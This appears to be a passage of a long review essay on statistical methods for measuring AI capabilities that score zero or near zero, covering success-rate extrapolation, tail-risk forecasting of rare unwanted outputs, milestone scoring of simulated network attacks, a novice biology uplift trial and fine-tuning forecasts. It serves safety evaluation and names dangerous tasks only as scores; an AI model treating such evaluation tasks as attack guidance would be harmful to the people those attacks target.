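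With so few successes, the individual estimates are rough. If the true rate is one in a thousand and the evaluator stops at the first success, the estimate averages almost seven in a thousand, because occasional early successes produce very high estimates. Waiting for more successes would reduce this error but require proportionally more attempts.

The team trained two series of language models, small even for 2023, with between 0.03 billion and 2.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On tasks where an ordinary test would have shown a success rate of zero, PassUntil measured rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily as the models grew.

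The team also derived a formula for this improvement. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Earlier work had found that a model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, falls as a power of the model's size. When token probabilities multiply, their losses add. If every loss shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*a*), where *N* is the number of parameters, the success probability is

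*p* = exp(−*cN*^(−*a*))

Here *c* is larger for harder answers, and *a* determines how quickly increasing model size helps. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is far more likely than all the others, that models improve at the same pace on each of its tokens, and that a large enough model would get every token right with certainty.

A curve like this can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, which matters in the later dispute over emergence. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and *a* is 0.5. Minus the logarithm of *p* is then 11.5. For a model ten times as large, the formula divides this number by the square root of ten, giving 3.64, which corresponds to a success probability of 2.6%. At a hundred times the size, the number is 1.15 and the model succeeds 32% of the time. An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts would almost certainly see no successes from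 the smallest, probably none from the middle one, and about three from the largest.

The forecast is very sensitive to *a*. If *a* is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same starting point leads to only 0.3% at ten times the size and 5.5% at a hundred times.

Hu and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicting the largest model's success rate. They fitted it to each test's average and to each question separately. For questions that the small models hardly ever solved, they used the models' loss on the correct answer to fill in missing data.

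| Test (model series) | Actual success rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (1) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Programming problems (2) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Questions about dates (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emojis (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract emphasises the prediction in the first row, the best of the four, which was off by just 0.05% of the true value. On the film questions, the same method's prediction was 19% too high. These are still good forecasts of rates that a normal test could barely detect, but they extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

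The formula failed on eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and admit that they could fit these curves only after the fact. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so some points on the curve were missing.

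They suggest that large models may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster and eventually takes over. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but this is weak support, because a formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better. On such a task, an evaluator who extrapolates from small models will expect success later than it comes, which is an unfortunate error in a safety forecast.

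### Predicting many attempts from a few

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. For a single task with success probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so if *p* is 1%, pass@100 is 63%. For a benchmark, pass@k is the average over the tasks. The standard estimator requires at least *k* attempts per task, so researchers with fewer must extrapolate.

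Researchers commonly extrapolate by drawing a straight line through the first part of the curve on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several flaws in this method. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also bend once only hard tasks remain unsolved. In the paper's tests, the straight line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

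Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across the tasks. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two numbers, and fit it to the successes and failures on each task. They also give each new attempt to the task that looks hardest, because an easy task has little effect on pass@k at high *k*, when the model will solve it anyway.

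They checked the predictions against existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. Using at most 10,000 attempts in total, they came closer to the true values than older methods did for every model and data set. The better statistical model may explain most of the improvement, because the benefit of dividing attempts unevenly among problems was difficult to isolate on real data. Their method also treats every attempt as a fresh start, so a user who shows the AI model its earlier errors and asks for a correction could do better than pass@k suggests.

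The method cannot help with a benchmark on which every task scores zero. The distribution that best fits a record of only failures has all its weight at zero, so it predicts failure at any number of attempts. The forecasts need information from tasks that the model sometimes solves.

Even when some attempts succeed, they may not show how the model would perform with more attempts. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that *n* attempts per task generally do not determine pass@k for k greater than *n*, however many tasks the evaluator adds. For example, suppose a model gets one attempt at each of a million tasks and solves 1% of them. It may have a 1% chance at every task, so a hundred attempts at each would solve about 63% of them. Or it may always solve 1% of the tasks and never the rest, so extra attempts would add nothing. One attempt at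 each of another million tasks would give about the same result in both cases, but a second attempt at each original task would distinguish them.

Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity on some of the same records of 10,000 attempts. For Llama-3-70B on a set of mathematics problems, they calculated that the results of 16 attempts per problem were consistent with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. On another set, the top of the range was less than twice the bottom with only 16 attempts per problem.

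Singh and Singh also tested the beta distribution as a forecasting tool. On a set of school mathematics problems, it understated the share left unsolved by a factor of at least 85. The model solved all but one of these problems more than 20% of the time, and solved the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. A smooth curve can't capture a single outlier like that. They don't reject such forecasts, but they want authors to publish the full range of possible answers alongside them.

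In their data, Llama-3-70B also failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 competitive programming tasks. For each of those 87, the upper bound on its success probability per attempt is 0.03%. If those probabilities are exactly zero, the expected share of the 140 tasks still unsolved after *k* = 1,000 attempts each is 71.3%. Under a Jeffreys prior, it is 67.8%. So even after 10,000 attempts per task, the choice of prior changes the result by 3.5 percentage points.

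### Extrapolating the tail

Rare outputs also make it hard for developers to predict how a model will behave after release. A safety test may include a thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast a model's behaviour across many more queries than the developer has tested.

Jones and colleagues measure, for each query, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when every output in the test was harmless, because one query may have a probability of one in a million and another one in a thousand. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, to estimate how the highest probability should grow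 as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and expect the top scores to lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

One set of experiments used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

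In principle, an evaluator who has tried a hundred prompts without success could use the method to forecast whether any of 100,000 similar prompts would work. But Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific text directly from the model's output probabilities. That is impossible for a task such as The Last Ones, where too many sequences of actions would succeed for anyone to list. In a smaller experiment, they estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 outputs per query. If all the estimates are zero, there is no line to fit. The forecast also covers only queries of the same kind, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds.

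### Events too rare to sample

Some probabilities are so low that plain sampling would practically never produce a success. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024), Wu and Hilton of ARC, an AI alignment research group, studied a very simple case. They gave small language models random inputs and tried to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The true probabilities, which they established with a huge number of samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Zero successes in that many samples gives an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000, which is tens of thousands of times too high for the rarest outputs.

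They compared two approaches.

- *Importance sampling* draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the alteration. If the change made a certain input a thousand times more likely, that input counts for only a thousandth.
- *Activation extrapolation* looks at the numbers inside the model. It records them for ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. It doesn't need a single success.

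Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling, although the simplest form of extrapolation only barely did. ARC is more interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. Its example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a given code is hopeless, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

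More recently, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full-length answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled from a modified copy of the model that shows the unwanted behaviour more often, then corrected the estimate for the difference. Their method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

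This is harder to do for capabilities. Angell's team could make the behaviour more common because the original model could already produce it but usually didn't. If the model lacks a skill, an evaluator would need another way to make success more frequent, without knowing what happens inside the model when it succeeds. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, and ARC acknowledges that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

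### What repetition requires

Measuring rare successes requires an unusually reliable grader. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and the grader wrongly passes one failure in 10,000. About ten out of every eleven recorded successes would then be false. The same error rate would go unnoticed on an ordinary benchmark. A person can catch these errors by checking each recorded success, which is feasible because there will be few of them.

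Lucky guesses cause the same trouble even with a perfect grader. Hu and colleagues removed nine of their fifty film questions because the titles were common words such as "it", which a model of any size will eventually produce. They also excluded multiple-choice tests because the score from guessing hides any small improvement. Numerical answers need similar care. If the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it.

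Finally, the attempts have to be cheap. Irregular's network challenge costs $40.18 per run, so the 299 attempts needed for a bound of 1% would cost about $12,000. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the same number of attempts on The Last Ones could use up to 30 billion tokens for one model in one set-up. With tasks this long, an evaluator can usually learn more from how far the model got in each attempt than from running a few more attempts that score zero.

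## Measuring partial progress and the help needed

Two models can score zero on a long task even if one fails at the first step and the other at the last. An evaluator who scores each step separately can tell these models apart and, with some further assumptions, can estimate the probability of success on a task that no attempt has completed. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of doing this in 2024, when they tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) on dangerous tasks. The milestone method multiplies the model's success rates on the separate steps. Expert best-of-N measures how much human help the model needs to finish the task.

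### Multiplying the steps

A milestone is an intermediate step that the evaluator scores separately. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the milestone method roughly as follows.

1. Divide the task into milestones that the model has to pass in a fixed order.
2. Run the model many times on the first milestone and record how often it succeeds.
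3. Start the model from a prepared state in which the first milestone is already complete, and measure how often it passes the second. Do the same for each later milestone.
4. Multiply the success rates.

The prepared state can be a human-written solution, which Phuong's team used, or a saved copy of one of the model's successful attempts at the earlier steps.

Suppose a task has four steps and the model passes each one 10% of the time. It then completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts, so an evaluator who runs 100 whole attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success. About ten of those attempts will reach the second step, one will reach the third, and probably none will reach the fourth, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about the later steps. If the evaluator instead runs 100 attempts at each step, with the earlier steps already completed, they can expect about ten successes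 at each one.

Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task in this way never makes the estimate less precise, provided the method's assumptions hold. If *p* is the chance of completing the whole task, the variance of the estimate from *N* whole attempts, relative to *p*², is

(1/*p* − 1)/*N*

For the milestone method with *N* tries at each step, it is approximately the sum of the same expression over the steps:

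[(1/*p*₁ − 1) + (1/*p*₂ − 1) + …]/*N*

In the example, the first formula gives 9,999/*N* and the second gives 36/*N*. Estimating from whole attempts therefore takes roughly 280 times as many runs to reach the same precision. Engineers use a method closely related to the second method, called subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare failures in structures and machines.

The gain depends on the strong assumption that the task can be completed only by passing every milestone in the given order. The method also gives an estimate of zero if any step has no successes. For a step that the model passes 10% of the time, all ten tries fail in about 35% of tests.

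### Counting the help

Phuong's team used expert best-of-N for steps the model could not pass. Each time the model has to act, the evaluator generates several possible continuations and sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the model continues from there.

If the expert picks the continuation at rank *i*, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The evaluator repeats this for every action in the run. These factors come from information theory, where pointing to an item with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits. They can serve as probabilities because they add up to 1 over an endless list, and they get smaller further down the list, so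 picking a lower-ranked continuation counts as more help.

The penalty never disappears. If a task takes ten actions and the first continuation on the list is right every time, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, even for an agent that never fails. Højmark and colleagues show that no conversion table could fix this. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate but barely changes the agent's chance of success. With enough added steps, the easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one.

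The evaluator should correct for the expert's help by comparing how often the model takes a step alone with how often it takes that step under the expert's guidance, as in the importance sampling described earlier. If fourteen of sixteen continuations are useful, the factor for that action should be close to 14/16. The rank is the wrong thing to measure because it doesn't show how often the model would have made a useful choice by itself.

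On very hard steps, the same rule could cause the opposite error. With sixteen continuations, the lowest possible factor is 1/272. If a useful continuation comes up once in 10,000 tries, and the evaluator counts only the runs in which one came up, the estimate will be too high. Models score zero on this kind of step, so it matters that the method can be wrong in either direction.

### Testing both methods against known success rates

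Højmark and colleagues tried the two methods on ten tasks that the models could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with actual success rates. Most tasks involved running code or solving logic and mathematics problems, and the team chose tasks with a natural order of steps. GPT-4o attempted six, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. For each task, the team ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone, starting the later milestones from the model's own earlier successes. The expert method took more work, so they ran it only three times per task, with sixteen continuations at each action.

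They graded whole attempts in two ways. Strict grading required the model to submit the correct answer at every milestone in the right order. Outcome grading counted only the final answer. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Actual success, strict | Actual success, outcome only | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number again and again | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |
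| Calculate quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 30% | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Modify a script, run it and modify it again | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |

The expert estimates had little relation to the actual rates and were too low on all ten tasks, even though the team had left out failed expert runs, which should have raised the estimates. The flaw is clearest in the doubling task, which has eight milestones. Taking the first choice at every milestone gives an estimate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, but the model almost never failed the task.

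The milestone method did well under strict grading, where the actual rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. Under outcome grading, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low each time. Two of the misses were by less than two percentage points and could be chance, since a rate measured in 100 attempts is itself uncertain, but the other five were larger.

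The two gradings differ because a model can reach the right answer without passing every milestone as planned. It may solve the parts of a crossword or fix the bugs in a large program in a different order. The milestone method counts only successes by the planned route, so it suits tasks with practically one route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, then create the wallet, then generate an address. On other tasks, a capable model that finds a route nobody thought of will look weaker than it is, which is an unfortunate error in a safety test.

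For most of the ten tasks, the estimate was within a factor of about two of the actual rate, which is good enough for many decisions. But it was thirty times too low for the script task, which had the lowest success rate of the ten. This was partly because few attempts passed the first milestone, and those that did left poor code for the second. When the team restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above the actual rate under either grading. A prepared state can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

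None of the tasks had an actual success rate of zero, and only the script task had one below 20%. The test is therefore good evidence that alternative routes cause underestimates, but much weaker evidence of how large the error becomes when the real chance of success is one in 10,000.

### When every step scores zero

Sometimes the model fails at every milestone, even from a prepared state. Two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, did so on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones from Phuong's tests. Each model failed all ten unguided tries at each milestone. The mathematical preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record proves.

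Ten failures at a single step are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%, at the 97.5% confidence level that the preprint uses. Multiplying four such bounds gives 0.9% for the whole task, but the forty failures together give a much lower bound. If the success rate at every step were 31%, all forty attempts would fail only about once in 2.6 million tests. Among the combinations of rates compatible with all forty failures, the chance of passing all four steps in a row is highest when each rate is 8.8%, which makes it 0.006%.

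Someone who wants to misuse a model will try more than once, so the preprint calculates the risk for a whole campaign of attempts. It measures a campaign in step attempts, each of which is one try at one step. The risk depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Let *B* be the number of step attempts, *k* the number of steps and *P* the product of the steps' success rates.

- *Each failure sends the agent back to the start.* The agent completes the task only with an unbroken run of *k* successes. That run can end at any attempt from number *k* to number *B*, which gives *B* − *k* + 1 possible positions, so the completion risk is at most (*B* − *k* + 1) × *P*.
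- *The agent keeps its progress.* It needs *k* successes in total, which may be spread over all the attempts. There are *B*!/(*k*!(*B* − *k*)!) ways to choose which attempts those are, so the completion risk is at most that number times *P*.

With four steps and *P* at 0.006%, the first formula shows that the risk of completion is at most 1% for up to 169 step attempts. The formula overcounts slightly because it allows the winning run to begin in the middle of another run. A computer-assisted proof, which checked more than a million small regions of possible success rates, raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 9 step attempts by the formula and 10 by an exact calculation.

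So the same forty failures cover 185 step attempts in one case and 10 in the other. In a longer campaign of 100 step attempts, if the true rate were 8.8% at every step, an agent that had to start over after each failure would have at most a 0.6% chance of completing the task, while an agent that kept its progress would have a 98% chance.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also calculate how the certified number of step attempts changes with test size. The figures below are for a completion risk of at most 1%, and the figures for starting over come from the formula.

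| Steps | Failures at each step | Certified step attempts if each failure means starting over | Certified step attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

If progress is kept after a failure, doubling the test roughly doubles the number of attempts it covers. An evaluator who wants to rule out a campaign of a thousand step attempts would need about a thousand failures at each step, which is almost as much work as ordinary repetition. If failures erase progress, the number of attempts covered grows much faster, because a small reduction in each of the four rates compounds in their product.

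On many computer tasks, I expect an agent to keep at least part of its progress, and the preprint also covers tasks in which some steps act as checkpoints. An agent that has written half a program still has the file after its next mistake, and its user can save a copy of the machine after each successful step. However, an intruder removed from a network by its defenders may have to start again.

The last row of the table should also make evaluators cautious. If each failure means starting over, going from four steps to six, with ten failures at each, raises the certified number from 169 to more than 222,000, even though the test contains only twenty more failures. Nearly all of the increase comes from assuming that the agent must pass two additional steps. If an evaluator has split two steps artificially, or if the agent can skip them, the larger figure is meaningless.

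The preprint's guarantees also require that the model's chance of passing a step in real use is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Tries from prepared states cannot test this assumption, however many are run. The script task above shows why it may fail, since the estimate rose sharply when the starting point was a different solution. It would also fail if an agent learned from its mistakes during a campaign.

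A hidden common cause would make the estimate from multiplication even less accurate. Suppose that a run succeeds at every step if the agent begins with a sensible plan and fails at every step otherwise, and that 8.8% of runs begin with such a plan. The chance of completing the whole task in a single run would then be 8.8%, almost 1,500 times the 0.006% that multiplication gives. Even so, a test of forty separate tries would have about a 1 in 40 chance of producing no successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their figures for the Gemini record as a conditional calculation and make no claim about what the models could do.

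### An attack in 32 steps

The Last Ones, the simulated network attack from the opening section, is a good test of whether partial scores give any warning. McFadyen and colleagues score it as the share of its 32 steps that a model completes. In their runs, the models learned whether they had completed the whole attack but received no signal about partial progress. There are no defenders to throw the model out, so a failed step presumably uses up little more than tokens. This makes the attack close to the case in which the agent keeps its progress.

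Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's April tests. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of its ten attempts. Models that average 16 steps can have very different chances of finishing, so that average does not mean a model is halfway to being able to finish. The table illustrates this with four invented models and assumes, for simplicity, that an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Invented model | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
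|---|---|---|
| Passes every step 95.3% of the time | 16 | 22% |
| Always passes the first 16 steps, never the 17th | 16 | 0% |
| Passes 31 steps 99% of the time, and the last one 0.1% of the time | 26.5 | 0.07% |
| The same rates, but the hard step comes first | 0.03 | 0.07% |

The top two models have the same partial score, but one would probably finish within a few attempts and the other never will. The bottom two have the same chance of finishing, but their scores make one look almost done and the other hopeless. This happens because the average depends on where the hard steps are in the sequence, which is unrelated to how hard they are.

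The published averages suggest that the difficulty of the real attack is uneven. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 steps in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged just under 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three complete attempts. This would fit an attack with a hard stretch somewhere past the middle and a fair chance of finishing for a model that gets through it. The averages aren't enough to prove this, and a record of where each attempt stopped would be more useful.

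The partial score showed that Opus 4.6 could carry out a large part of a network attack without help, which an official would want to know and which the score of zero hid. It also correctly suggested that later models would get further, but it didn't indicate when one would finish the attack. Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by about two months, and in May AISI reported that another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. From the figure of 16 steps alone, an evaluator could have expected the first success within weeks or within years, depending on how hard the remaining steps were.

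Partial scores, like final scores, depend on the token budget. AISI gave two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a tenth as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.6. A chart of the average steps completed by each model would therefore reflect differences in token budget as well as improvements between models, unless the evaluator compares every model at the same number of tokens.

The partial score on Cooling Tower had a different weakness. Mythos Preview never reached the industrial part in April, so the score covered only the ordinary steps. This could be fixed with the milestone method, by starting some attempts from a prepared state just inside the industrial network. If the April version had passed the industrial steps from there, AISI would have known that only the ordinary steps were keeping it from finishing. AISI already uses one prepared state of this kind, since both of its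 simulated attacks begin after the intruder has gained access to the network.

An evaluator with limited money should probably spend it on the step where most attempts stop. Repeated tries from just before that step would show whether the model passes it rarely or never, and the bound from the previous section would apply to those tries. Developers can also use this information to reward a model for partial progress during training, even if it has never finished the task.

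### A laboratory trial with few completions

Partial scores can also help measure how much an AI model helps a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI chatbots. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

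The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine completions are too few to compare two groups, which is similar to the problem with a zero result. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

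The organisers had planned for much higher success rates: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling the DNA. Using a statistical model of how far people got, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

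The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps within a task are not independent. Everyone who has completed the fifth step has also completed the first four, so a group that gains an early lead tends to keep it for several steps. More people in the AI group started the tasks, and they sent their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as the other group. On the DNA task, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Some of the lead may therefore reflect faster starts.

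The evidence of a benefit was stronger for growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% completed this task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in completion rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison is weaker because attendance can depend on how well the work is going.

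Hong and colleagues also combined the completion rates of all five tasks in a separate statistical model, which did not use the 22 steps. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. They did this analysis after seeing that completions were rare, and both ranges include 1, which would mean no benefit. The upper ends are perhaps the most useful part, because they make a very large benefit from these models unlikely under the conditions of the trial. A 1.42-fold increase would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to 9.4%, and a trial would need more than a thousand people in each group to detect that reliably.

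Even a higher completion rate would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they separated the tasks, so participants never carried one piece of work from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and more experienced users might do better.

The trial does not show whether the AI group's lead would have led to completions with more time. A later trial could test this by starting some people in both groups at the difficult late steps, with the earlier steps already done. If the people with AI still did better, AI would be helping with the steps that stop most novices as well as with getting started.

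## Training the model on the task

When a model scores zero on a task, an evaluator can judge how far it is from succeeding by training it on the task and recording how much training it needs before it succeeds.

Language models learn most of what they can do in pretraining, a long first stage of learning to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually of one kind of task. It can help answer both of the minister's questions. The present model may manage the task after a little fine-tuning, and the amount it needs may indicate how much better a later model must be to manage the task without any.

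### Moving the threshold

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method. They used OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and treated checkpoints from different stages of pretraining as separate models. They ranked the checkpoints by pretraining loss, which is lower for better models. When the loss falls by 0.1, the model's probability for the correct next token rises by about 10% on average.

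They first tested each checkpoint with a few-shot prompt, which contains a handful of worked examples. Scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain threshold, and then they rose. The team described this with a line that is flat and then climbs:

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the model's loss, *E* is the threshold, *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is how steeply the score rises as the loss falls below *E*. If *E* is 1.8, *A* is 100 and *B* is 25%, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% and a model with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%.

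After fine-tuning, the scores followed the same shape, but the threshold lay at a higher loss, so weaker models succeeded. Checkpoints with the same loss behaved alike whether they had 3 or 13 billion parameters. More fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further, roughly according to the formula

*E*(*D*) = *k* · log(*D*)^*a* + *C*

where *D* is the number of examples and the other three letters are constants that the evaluator fits to the data.

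Suppose *k* is 0.02, *a* is 1.5 and *C* is 1.8. The threshold is 2.30 after training on 5,000 examples, 2.11 after 500, and 1.84 after five. If the best existing model has a loss of 2.0, the evaluator can observe the first two thresholds, because existing models fall on both sides of them. No existing model has a loss as low as the third, but the evaluator can extrapolate the curve to it. A few-shot prompt contains about five examples, so Snell and colleagues treat a prompted model as if it had trained on that many. Here they would forecast that models will start to succeed without fine-tuning once their loss falls below 1.84.

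### How good the forecasts were

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where the answer was already known. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints all scored at or near the level of guessing, while the larger models eventually rose above it. The team fitted the formulas to the small checkpoints alone and used the larger models to find the actual threshold. For the longest-range forecast that worked, the last column of the table shows how much more compute (arithmetic operations in training) the first successful model had used than the best model used to make the forecast.

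| Benchmark | Actual threshold (loss) | Forecast | Error | Reach in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.814 | 1.855 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.984 | 2.006 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.827 | 1.830 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 1.833 | 1.769 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

The team counts a forecast as successful if it falls within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). All four forecasts succeed, but the margin is wide. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter models differ by 0.1 nats, and the larger one took about 2.6 times as much compute. If OpenLLaMA improves at a similar rate, guessing that success would begin right after the last checkpoint would probably also have passed on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

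The stated uncertainty was also too small. For MMLU and CoLA, the actual threshold fell outside the method's 90% interval. If the intervals were accurate, two or more misses out of four would happen only about one time in twenty. On CoLA, models succeeded earlier than the predicted range, which is the more dangerous kind of error if the skill is harmful.

The forecasts were sometimes badly wrong when the team left out some of the data. On CommonsenseQA, removing the most recent checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, making the forecast useless. Of 72 such refits across the four benchmarks, 26 missed by more than 0.1 nats. An evaluator with only the smaller data set would not have known the forecast was bad.

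Snell and colleagues used the method to make one forecast about future models, on a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the threshold at which models begin to succeed. The forecast put that threshold for this model family at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of calculating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. They could not check the forecast because it concerns larger models trained on the same data as LLaMA 2, and newer models that write good code learned from different data.

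The method can forecast results for models trained with up to about four times as much compute, and sometimes only twice as much. That is not much for an official who wants years of warning. Snell and colleagues contrast this with forecasts for GPT-4 that reached a thousand times ahead, but those covered tasks on which small models already had some success.

### Later evidence on the threshold

No independent team seems to have tested the extrapolation on a new family of models, but other studies have examined parts of it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among those trained before November 2023, performance on MMLU rose above guessing at around 10²² operations of pretraining compute. Fine-tuning them on 64,000 multiple-choice questions lowered this threshold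 to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one seventeenth as much. GSM8K showed a similar shift. This confirms with many more models that fine-tuning moves the threshold, but it doesn't test whether the formula can find the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

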